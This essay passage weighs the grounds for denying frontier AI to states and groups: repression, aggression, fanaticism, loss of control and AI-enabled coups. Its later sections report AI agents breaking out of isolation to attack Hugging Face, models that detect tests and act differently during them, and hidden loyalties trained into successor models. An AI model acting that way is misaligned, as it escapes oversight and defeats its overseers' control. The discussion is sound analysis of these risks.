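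Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their evidence covers one country and a technology that is now old, and frontier AI might have a much larger effect. Their findings also complicate the case for denial, because Chinese firms supplied these systems themselves, and repression helped build the industry that American controls aim to slow. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

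Denying a government frontier AI may do less to prevent repression at home than to prevent aggression abroad if repression needs only ordinary models, which the government can build anyway, and conquest needs the very best ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-backed repression would do 60 units of harm and AI-backed conquest would do 30. If denial lowered the chance of repression by 5 percentage points and the chance of conquest by 30, it would avert an expected 3 units of harm from repression and 9 from conquest, even though repression would be the greater harm.

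### Whether repression spreads through exports

Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. Evidence on who buys the technology supports part of this claim. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used global trade data and found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers found no similar pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

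Political institutions also tended to weaken in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, the researchers attribute both the imports and the weaker institutions to governments seeking more control, and do not conclude that the technology caused the weakening. A president who buys cameras after a riot may also be planning to rig the next election, and could do that without Chinese help. The researchers found suggestive evidence that governments importing large amounts during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies than similar governments importing little. This evidence fits Anthropic's claim but is weaker than the company's wording implies.

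### Judging states by aggression

Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country, and that how a government treats its own people is a different matter from whether it threatens anyone else. If the fear is that a state will use AI weapons against others, he thinks the right test is whether that state is aggressive.

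He says the United States would do badly on this test. His examples include the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 2001, and the Trump administration's seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force. In his view, China has no comparable record. He also thinks Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself and others take this as preparation for an attack. The word "entente" reminds him of the alliances that helped turn a local crisis into the First World War.

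Robinson is right that denying AI to authoritarian states and denying it to aggressors would exclude different sets of states. Franco's Spain was authoritarian for decades and started no major war. Russia, which is authoritarian, invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003. Anyone who wants to deny AI to aggressors would need to look at how governments act abroad, since their domestic institutions are at best indirect evidence of that.

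His judgement of China is too generous, though. China fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. Its record since 1979 is still much more peaceful than America's, but the United States has had far more opportunity to use force at a distance. A state may behave peacefully because it has peaceful aims or because stronger states deter it, and it is hard to tell which from its past conduct.

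### Replies to the aggression test

Robinson notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from Chinese AI, and asks why that should alarm the United States. One reply is that a case for denial can rest on harm to anyone, including a state's own citizens. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people. More recently, Chinese authorities have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. A test based only on aggression abroad would exclude these harms.

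But much of the harm from denial would fall on those same citizens. A country without frontier AI might get new medicines later or have slower economic growth. Someone who wants to deny a dictatorship AI for its citizens' sake should show that denial would prevent enough repression to outweigh these losses. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic makes that comparison.

Another reply is that AI could remove the external restraints that have kept a country peaceful. A government with a decisive military lead would have less reason to fear retaliation, and one that could fight with machines would not have to explain casualties to soldiers' families. China's good behaviour while weaker than America would then be a poor guide to its behaviour once stronger. This reply is sound, but because it is about power, it applies to any country that might lead in AI. That includes the United States, although AI would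 remove less external restraint there because the country already faces less of it.

Domestic restraints on leaders also matter, and they differ by regime type. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship started international conflicts. Civilian regimes in which a powerful elite could punish the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while military regimes and those dominated by one person started more conflicts. The broad category "authoritarian" therefore predicts aggression poorly, but AI might make it a better predictor. If a leader could use AI to monitor colleagues and govern without their support, a fairly cautious party dictatorship could turn into the more dangerous personal kind. Many observers think Xi Jinping has already moved China toward personal rule without frontier AI.

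### What the democratic peace shows

Supporters of the regime test can also appeal to the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. It is one of the most robust patterns in international relations. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden factor that caused peace could explain the pattern away only if it were at least 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of states.

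Scholars still disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, open capital markets and similar interests between states explain this peace better than democracy does. Others have challenged his statistics. If Gartzke is right, a richer China with open capital markets would be less dangerous whether or not it held free elections, and cutting it off from trade could be a mistake.

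The democratic peace is the pattern that democracies rarely fight each other. It gives some reason to expect that a democratic China and the United States would not fight, and so that a Chinese lead in AI would be less frightening if China were a democracy. The evidence that democracies are peaceful towards everyone is much weaker. Democracies have often fought autocracies, and have sometimes attacked first. The democratic peace therefore gives an autocracy little reason to be less afraid of an American lead in AI.

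Michael Doyle, who did much to revive the idea in the 1980s, warned in *Liberalism and World Politics* (1986) that liberal governments give each other the benefit of the doubt but tend to assume that other governments are hostile, partly because those governments mistreat their own people. He wrote that either assumption may be accurate, and that either may also be self-fulfilling. The assumption of hostility is close to the inference that Robinson objects to in Amodei, and Doyle's warning applies even if that inference is often correct.

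### Decent peoples and outlaw states

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls asks which non-liberal societies liberal ones should accept as equals. He argues that they should accept "decent" societies, which meet two conditions. First, a decent society has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through diplomacy and trade. Second, it respects basic human rights, consults the different groups within it, and governs by a system of law that its officials sincerely believe serves the common good. It need not hold free elections or treat all religions equally. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other faiths and lets their members voice dissent. Rawls says liberal peoples should not use sanctions to push such a society towards liberalism.

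Rawls uses the term "outlaw state" for a state that refuses to follow reasonable rules between peoples. Such a state is typically willing to go to war to advance its interests. Rawls also thinks other states may impose sanctions for grave violations of human rights at home. He wanted liberal peoples to keep some nuclear weapons while outlaw states existed, partly to stop those states from obtaining and using such weapons. He did not write about AI, but his reasoning could justify denying it to the same states.

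Rawls's line avoids the weaknesses of both simpler tests. Denying AI to every authoritarian state would include governments like Kazanistan's, which don't do enough harm to justify denial, while denying it only to aggressors would leave out a government that committed atrocities only within its borders. Rawls would also have had reason to reject Amodei's stronger suggestion that autocracy as such may become unacceptable. Amodei could answer that Rawls assumed a decent government would stay decent, whereas AI might free it from the need to consult its people. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how likely such governments are to change once they have AI.

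This line is harder to apply to real states. The mass detention of Uyghurs makes it difficult to call China decent, even if one accepts Robinson's view of its foreign policy. A liberal constitution is not enough to clear the United States either. Rawls wrote that a liberal society becomes an outlaw state if it goes to war for wealth or power, and he criticised the United States for helping to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Because his test depends on a state's conduct, the result can change when that conduct does. Anyone who used the test to decide whom to deny AI would need to say in advance what a government must do to regain access.

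### Why different systems feel threatening

Officials who apply any of these tests also have to account for how a state's ideology affects their own sense of threat. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas found that leaders of great powers tend to feel more threatened by another state the further its ideology is from their own. They expect to come into conflict with such a state eventually, and they fear that its success will encourage their opponents at home.

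In the 1930s, for example, British and French conservatives tended to worry more about the Soviet Union than socialists in the same countries did, which made them reluctant to ally with it against Nazi Germany. Since both groups faced the same foreign armies, their different fears came largely from their own politics. The conservatives underestimated Germany, which later attacked both countries.

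An official who feels sure that China would misuse AI may therefore be reacting partly to how different its system is, so that feeling is only weak evidence about China. Haas's finding suggests that Chinese leaders would fear American AI for the same reason. Evidence of what a state has done, such as detaining a minority or preparing an invasion, is a better basis for denial because people with different politics can check it.

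Authoritarian rule alone does not explain American policy toward China, because the United States treats Vietnam very differently. Communist parties rule both countries without competitive elections, and both governments jail their critics. Yet in 2023 the United States and Vietnam raised their relations to the highest level of diplomatic partnership that Vietnam offers. Vietnam has no AI industry capable of challenging America's, and it shares American worries about Chinese power.

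## Fanatical belief as a ground for denial

Vietnam and North Korea are both one-party states with communist roots, but most people would be far more alarmed to see North Korea obtain frontier AI. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay, David Althaus and his co-authors propose a test that could explain the difference. They argue that the worst danger comes from how people hold their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are, and that keeping powerful AI from fanatics is crucial.

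### The three marks of fanaticism

The three marks of fanatical belief are absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. Fanatics usually base their certainty on a holy book, a leader or a party they treat as infallible. The camp they consider evil tends to grow. For example, Stalin executed fellow communists who followed Trotsky, and the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered Muslims it considered insufficiently pious.

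All three traits come in degrees, and Althaus and colleagues think the most dangerous people have high levels of each. A Nazi who is unsure of his racial theories might change his mind. Someone who hates a whole people but rejects violence will probably not kill anyone.

Amodei and many others judge states by their form of government, but Althaus and his co-authors prefer to look at beliefs, partly because they think fanatics create totalitarian governments more often than totalitarian governments create fanatics. Lenin, Mao and Hitler all held violent convictions years before they took power, and someone who thinks much of humanity is evil can hardly accept its right to vote. AI could also give one person or a small group the power to do harm that once required a state.

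The argument for denying fanatics advanced AI depends on a prediction that very advanced technology will end most deaths from hunger and disease, so the future will depend more on what powerful people want for its own sake. A ruler who tortures opponents to stay in power might stop once AI had made him secure, but one who thinks unbelievers deserve to suffer would have no reason to stop. Even an AI that served his deeper wishes might not restrain him, because he may want most of all to become more devout.

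Beliefs are much harder to check than institutions, though. Outsiders can see whether a country holds competitive elections, but they have to guess whether its leaders are sincere, and a cynic can recite the same slogans as a believer. The historical argument also relies on hindsight. Europe between the world wars had many people with all three traits, and most of them never gained power. Hitler did, partly because Germany was in an economic crisis and conservative politicians thought they could control him.

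### How fanaticism obstructs bargaining

A government that controls AI can deny a hostile state access outright or offer it in return for inspections and limits on use. Such an offer works only if that state will bargain and keep its word. Althaus and colleagues explain why fanatics often won't by drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

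Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each. The weaker state has a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker state and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger one. Both do better than war under any settlement that gives the weaker state between 0.2 and 0.4 and gives the stronger state the rest.

Overconfidence can rule out such a settlement. If the weaker state's leaders believe that God or history has given them a 60% chance of winning, they will demand at least 0.5, and the stronger state will refuse. In 2014 ISIS, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, went to war against a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces.

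Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else, can cause a war even when leaders judge their chances correctly. If the weaker state's leaders value a whole holy city at 1 but see no value in having only part of it, a settlement that gives them 30% of the city is worth nothing to them. A 30% chance of winning the whole city is worth 0.2 after subtracting 0.1 for the losses from war, so they fight.

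Real disputes over sacred values are sometimes easier to settle than this example suggests. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Offers of money made people with sacred values more hostile, but they were less opposed if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

Fanatics' threats are also more credible than their promises. Someone who thinks you are evil may well hurt you, but has little reason to keep a bargain with you. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to demand more later. Less than two years after that, Hitler broke his pact with Stalin. In the numerical example, the stronger state might refuse to concede even 0.3 if it expected a second demand.

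Fanaticism strengthens the case for refusing AI to a government outright, because conditional access depends on promises, and a fanatical government's promises are harder to trust. Inspections can make up for some of the missing trust, but the government has to let the inspectors in.

### Atrocities since 1800

Althaus and colleagues support their case with a list of 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten deadliest killed 181 million, and the researchers judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them. The exceptions are the First World War and the rule of King Leopold II of Belgium in the Congo.

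They then classified deaths by the type of regime responsible and by whether the motive was fanatical. This analysis covers only events that killed more than 500,000 people, so its percentages are of 253 million deaths, not 266 million.

| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths (millions) | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 | 30% |
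| Democracies | under 8 | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors of any kind | 174 | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors of any kind | 40 | 16% |

About 39 million deaths, or 15%, fall into neither of the last two groups, and the essay does not explain this remainder. Even if all of those deaths had non-fanatical causes, fanatics would account for 69% of the total.

The two classifications overlap heavily, since 138 million of the deaths attributed to fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes. A test for totalitarian rule would miss 36 million deaths attributed to fanatics, while a test for fanaticism would miss 15 million that occurred under totalitarian regimes. A test for undemocratic rule of any kind would capture 229 million deaths, or about 90%, but it would also cover most governments since 1800, and the great majority of those never killed on this scale.

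These figures cannot be used to estimate how likely a fanatical government is to commit an atrocity, because the list contains only cases in which one happened. Researchers would also have to count the fanatical governments and movements that killed few people.

### Disputes about the death tolls

Some critics call the method circular because it counts intentional killing and then finds that people with murderous beliefs did most of it. Althaus and his co-authors answer that people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal power, so the result could have been different. They are right, but their standard for a fanatical cause is so loose that few large atrocities would be entirely free of one. They attribute even the two exceptions in the top ten partly to fanaticism, citing colonial racism and fervent nationalism. They also say that they are not historians and are unsure about many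 of the classifications.

Althaus and colleagues leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they estimate killed about 30 million. They regard both as unintended. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse.

Adding 30 million deaths for India and 30 million for China would raise the total to 313 million. The fanatical share would be 65% if fanaticism caused the Chinese famine and 56% if it did not. Fanatics would account for most of the deaths either way, but the low share for democracies is less robust. It would rise from under 3% to roughly 10% if Britain counted as a democracy throughout, although Britain denied the vote to most of its own adults for much of this period and to nearly all Indians.

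Another objection is that ideology often accompanies violence that would have happened anyway. The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire while tolerating many religions. One critic argued that a cure for fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, and that large imbalances of power are the deeper problem. The reply was that preventing the next Hitler would be very valuable, and that a dominant state with liberal values can keep the peace. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) gives each side some support. Eswaran treats the desire for territory as the basic motive and group identity as something that strengthens it. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities.

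In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that most perpetrators of mass killing are not zealots, and that leaders usually justify it with ordinary ideas about security and self-defence, taken to extremes. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War. If he is right, a test for fanaticism would miss governments that kill because they feel threatened, and a race for AI could make many governments feel that way.

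### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues worry especially about fanatics who think their enemies deserve to suffer, because advanced AI might let them inflict suffering on a vast scale, perhaps forever. To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with endless extreme suffering.

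The researchers looked for people who agreed with this and answered two other questions consistently, choosing "forever" as the time the worst offenders should spend in unbearable pain and saying that at least 1% of humanity deserved that fate. After removing respondents who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or badly contradicted themselves, the researchers analysed the remaining 1,084. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all the conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

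Someone who clicked at random would meet the conditions only about 4% of the time, so random answers alone cannot explain these results. But only about a third of respondents passed the checks, and in Pakistan only 13% did. The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States mainly through one website and people in the other countries through another, so some of the difference between countries may reflect who uses each site. Many respondents may also have treated a strange hypothetical question as a chance to condemn evil, without wanting anyone to build a hell.

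The survey is a poor guide to which governments should have AI, because rulers are not a random sample of their citizens. China is in the higher group, for example, even though Althaus and his co-authors regard its leaders as pragmatic. The results are more relevant to individuals. If even 1% of people in every country sincerely want their enemies to suffer for ever, it matters a great deal who controls AI within each country.

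### Which states the test would exclude

Althaus and colleagues regard only three states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban. Together these states have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. They write that it is next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in the AI race.

These three states could not afford many AI chips, so refusing to sell to them loses little revenue but also achieves little. They are more likely to steal a frontier model than to train one, and North Korea and Iran both have capable state hackers. The danger from fanatical states is therefore a better argument for guarding model weights than for restricting chip sales.

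Yet Althaus and his co-authors also support the American chip controls, which they acknowledge mainly target China. They suspect that most members of the Chinese Communist Party are careerists, and note that 40% believe in feng shui, which fits poorly with Marxist materialism. The main target of the controls therefore does not meet their own test for fanaticism.

One could still defend the controls by arguing that China might share its AI with Iran or North Korea, as Nazi Germany shared rocket and jet designs with Japan. But that risk is mainly a reason to stop China from passing the technology on. It may even count against the controls, since the essay also warns that rivalry with the United States pushes China and these states closer together.

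A better defence is that China could become fanatical later. An authoritarian government already has much of the central machinery that a totalitarian one needs, and Mao died only in 1976. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pragmatic China would do 10 units of harm with frontier AI and a fanatical one would do 100. If the chance of a fanatical turn is 5%, the expected harm is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5

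Even an unlikely change of this kind would therefore raise the expected harm by nearly half. But officials who use this argument against China should make the same calculation for the United States. Althaus and colleagues see growing polarisation there and a risk that someone will use AI to seize power.

Oscar Delaney's post *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* (2025) makes a case against Chinese leadership in AI that does not depend on fanaticism. Delaney notes that Taiwan shares the mainland's cultural heritage but scores much better on liberalism and pluralism, so the problem seems to be the party's rule rather than "Chinese values". Delaney thinks a future run by the party might give most beings a reasonable life but would miss the much greater value that continued moral progress could bring. This argument could support chip controls on China, but it is about the form of government,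 and the harm Delaney predicts is a lost opportunity rather than an atrocity. By itself, the test for fanaticism only weakly supports the controls.

### Whether liberals can be fanatics

Althaus and colleagues recommend classical liberalism, with its open debate, individual rights and separation of powers, as a defence against fanaticism. Critics have asked whether they judge it more leniently than other ideologies. One critic, a sociology doctoral student from Indonesia, pointed to the massacres there in 1965–66, when the army and its civilian allies killed between 500,000 and one million people in a purge of communists. Western governments that presented liberal democracy as a model for the world encouraged the purge and supplied intelligence for it.

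The reply accepted that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that treated communists as absolutely evil and allowed any means against them. It argued that American officials had betrayed liberal principles. Other critics objected that communists excuse Stalin's crimes in the same way.

Althaus and his co-authors answered that American officials hid covert operations from Congress and the public because the operations violated the principles of their own political system, whereas Lenin's followers concentrated power and suppressed class enemies as a matter of doctrine. Liberal countries also have courts, elections and a free press, which can expose and correct crimes.

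This is a fair distinction between the doctrines, but it gives limited reassurance about who should hold powerful AI. General Suharto, who came to power through the massacres, ruled until 1998. The American government did not release many of the embassy files recording the killings until 2017. Correction that takes decades would be little use if AI had already made a government's power permanent. And if fanatics were shaping American policy in 1965, a democratic constitution did not keep them out of power. A government that denies AI to others on this ground should therefore apply the same test to itself.

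The essay warns that almost any ideology can develop a fanatical form, including effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible, to which much of the essay's audience belongs. One critic worried that people who care about the very distant future could justify almost anything today for the sake of the countless people who might live then, and the authors shared this concern. They also warn against trying to strip fanatics of power regardless of the consequences, because that could lead to war. Officials would have all three marks of fanaticism if they were certain of their own virtue, thought their rivals were evil and would do anything to keep AI from them.

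### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of deterrence

Fanatics can be dangerous without controlling a state. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect that mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Althaus and colleagues write that the sect tried to create a global pandemic, but its known actions were more limited. It worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax, which do not normally spread from person to person, and sent members to Zaire in 1992, apparently to look for the Ebola virus.

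Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, about 10,000 members in Japan and several trained scientists, but its biological weapons never worked. When it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study published in 2011. They found that the sect's chemical programme was much more successful, and that hands-on experience was very important in making both kinds of weapon. A capable AI model might make up for some missing experience. Chip controls would do little to prevent this, because a sect would need access to a finished model, not a data centre.

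Deterrence works differently against a fanatical sect than against a fanatical state. The rulers of a state have a country to lose, and their enemies know where to retaliate. Mao's China, for example, never used the nuclear weapons it first tested in 1964. A sect may have no territory, and it can attack without revealing who was responsible. Some of its members may welcome death. Althaus and his co-authors think literal belief in heaven makes some suicide bombers impossible to deter.

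Aum's leaders did fear the police. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound, the leaders got rid of most of their sarin. In March, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and used it to attack the subway, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Two months later the police found their leader, Shoko Asahara, hiding in a secret compartment with a large amount of cash. The threat of arrest had first made the sect more cautious, but later helped to provoke its worst attack. Keeping such groups from getting dangerous capabilities in the first place is therefore especially important.

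Suppliers would have found it hard to identify Aum by its beliefs. The Japanese authorities recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989, and it ran computer shops and bought chemicals through front companies. Screening customers for fanaticism would also exclude far too many people. Althaus and colleagues estimate from surveys about religious law and political violence that 500 million to one billion people could count as fanatics, but hardly any of them will ever try to build a weapon of mass destruction. An AI company can more easily limit what all unvetted customers can do with its models, whatever they believe.

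## Reasons for restriction that apply to every holder

Some reasons for restricting frontier AI would apply even if every government and customer had good values. A well-meaning developer could lose control of its system, and officials in a democracy could use AI to seize power. Suppliers also cannot reliably tell which of their millions of customers mean harm.

### When nobody can control the system

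Max Tegmark argued in an October 2024 essay against the entente strategy that the United States would lose a race to AGI even if it finished first, because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. They mostly train models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi to hide his opinions. He thinks an AI that was smarter than its makers and had different goals would by default end up in charge.

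A coalition that scales up quickly, as Amodei recommends, would therefore probably reach AGI before learning how to control it. China would race too, and both sides would cut corners. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either reaches AGI.

He would instead let companies sell any AI that people can control and that meets national safety standards. The developer of an AGI would first have to quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already do. He expects China and the United States to impose such standards on their own companies without waiting for a treaty, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. But a government that trusts its engineers to keep control would not have that motive, and would see the standards as a handicap.

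Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. People came to want the taste, and later invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence might likewise have aims far from those its makers intended, and use the world's matter and energy to pursue them. Everyone would die as a side effect, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they usually do.

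Yudkowsky and Soares would deny superintelligence to everyone, including the United States and its allies. Under the treaty they propose, inspectors would monitor any group of chips above a low limit, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024, and governments would be ready to destroy data centres that broke the rules.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are less certain of disaster, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they argue that loss of control is plausible enough to act on, given the stakes. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

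They also think a race could start a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might both expect to win a conflict. A state that feared a sudden shift in power might attack early, or hand decisions about nuclear launches to machines, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. They acknowledge, however, that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless software. Two democracies would have less to fear from each other, but they would still face the uncertainty because it comes from the technology. The remaining danger in the paper's title is that the rival might win, and the harm from that does depend on the rival's values.

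AI systems already break their owners' rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This happened even though OpenAI did not want it to. The incident is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people regained control and could study what had gone wrong.

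### Whether a lead would buy time

The claim that the winner's values do not matter holds only while the technical problem stays unsolved. If a rival with an obedient AI would do 100 units of harm because of its values, the expected harm from those values is 10 units when the AI has a 10% chance of obeying its owner, and 90 units when the chance is 90%. Better methods of control therefore make it more important who holds the technology. A perfectly obedient AI would not seize power for itself, but it would carry out a dictator's orders.

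Two people can disagree about chip controls on China solely because they disagree about whether people will keep control of advanced AI. One may think permanent dictatorship is the most likely disaster because they assume the technical problem of controlling AI is nearly solved. The other may agree that dictatorship would be likely if people kept control, but consider it a minor risk because they doubt that people will.

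Aschenbrenner would use a lead to solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra year of safety work would raise k from 0.6 to 0.8, halving the risk of losing control from 40% to 20%. But if the problem needs ten more years of research, a lead of one or two years would do little. The leader would also have to slow down when the time came and know when it had succeeded. Success is hard to confirm because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

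Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right aims, and they ask how the United States would get so far ahead without provoking a preventive attack. A race would also take people and money away from safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to collaborate on safety.

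A government can gain a lead in AI by speeding up its own work or by slowing its rival's. Only the first necessarily brings dangerous systems closer, so someone who fears loss of control over AI could support chip controls and still oppose a crash programme at home. The case for the controls would then depend on whether the leader used the extra time for safety, and on how much hostility the controls caused, since hostility makes races riskier.

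Rendall and his co-authors put more hope in joint safety research than in denying access. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban would become harder to enforce each year. If Chinese and American developers both knew how to build a controllable system, it would matter less for everyone's survival which of them built one first.

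### How a few people could seize a democracy

Even if an AI is controllable, the people who control it could misuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. Amodei's ranking of the actors to fear reflects a similar worry, with democracies second and AI companies fourth.

An elected leader, like a dictator, could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. In a scenario from Forethought, a president insists during a crisis with a rival power that new military robots follow presidential orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president but never specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The robots would not have to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions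 when other units stayed out.

The head of an AI company could act more secretly. After replacing senior engineers with obedient AI, the executive could order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors until an army deployed one. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. A few insiders could also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, propaganda and planning.

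Forethought wrote about AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and some of its scenarios require armies or ministries to have automated much of their work. But the danger does not depend on the country's political system, and solving the control problem would not remove it. The danger would be greater if one company or government project were far ahead of the rest.

Forethought proposes limits on the people closest to the technology:

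- Developers should forbid their models to help with coups, and write the same rule into government contracts.
- Independent auditors should search models and training data for hidden loyalties, and security should restrain senior executives as well as outsiders.
- Several independent groups should have access to the strongest capabilities.
- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

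A determined leader could abolish many of these rules. Forethought answers that no single person could remove all of them, and that leaders may never attempt a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

These proposals make it look dangerous for a democracy to keep AI from its rivals by gathering its best researchers into a single secret project with the tightest possible security. Such a project could protect model weights from foreign spies, but it would also give a few officials sole access to the world's most powerful AI systems. Forethought advises against centralising development in this way unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

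### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Limits in government contracts, one of Forethought's proposals, led to a court battle in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

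Amodei explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove vital to national defence, but said today's models are too unreliable for them. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

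Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said that the Department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal (Fortune, 2026). He objected to a company setting the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

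Both sides disclaimed the two uses, so they were mainly arguing about who should decide. "Any lawful use" would let the Department do whatever the law allowed, including things that Amodei thinks the law should forbid. The Department's supporters can reply that elected politicians, not a private company, should close gaps in the law. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company may choose what it sells, at least until Congress acts.

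In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials more often give this label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments. Governments want this power to keep out foreign adversaries, but they can evidently also use it against a domestic company in a dispute over contract terms.

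Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She observed that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order blocked the wider measures, including a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

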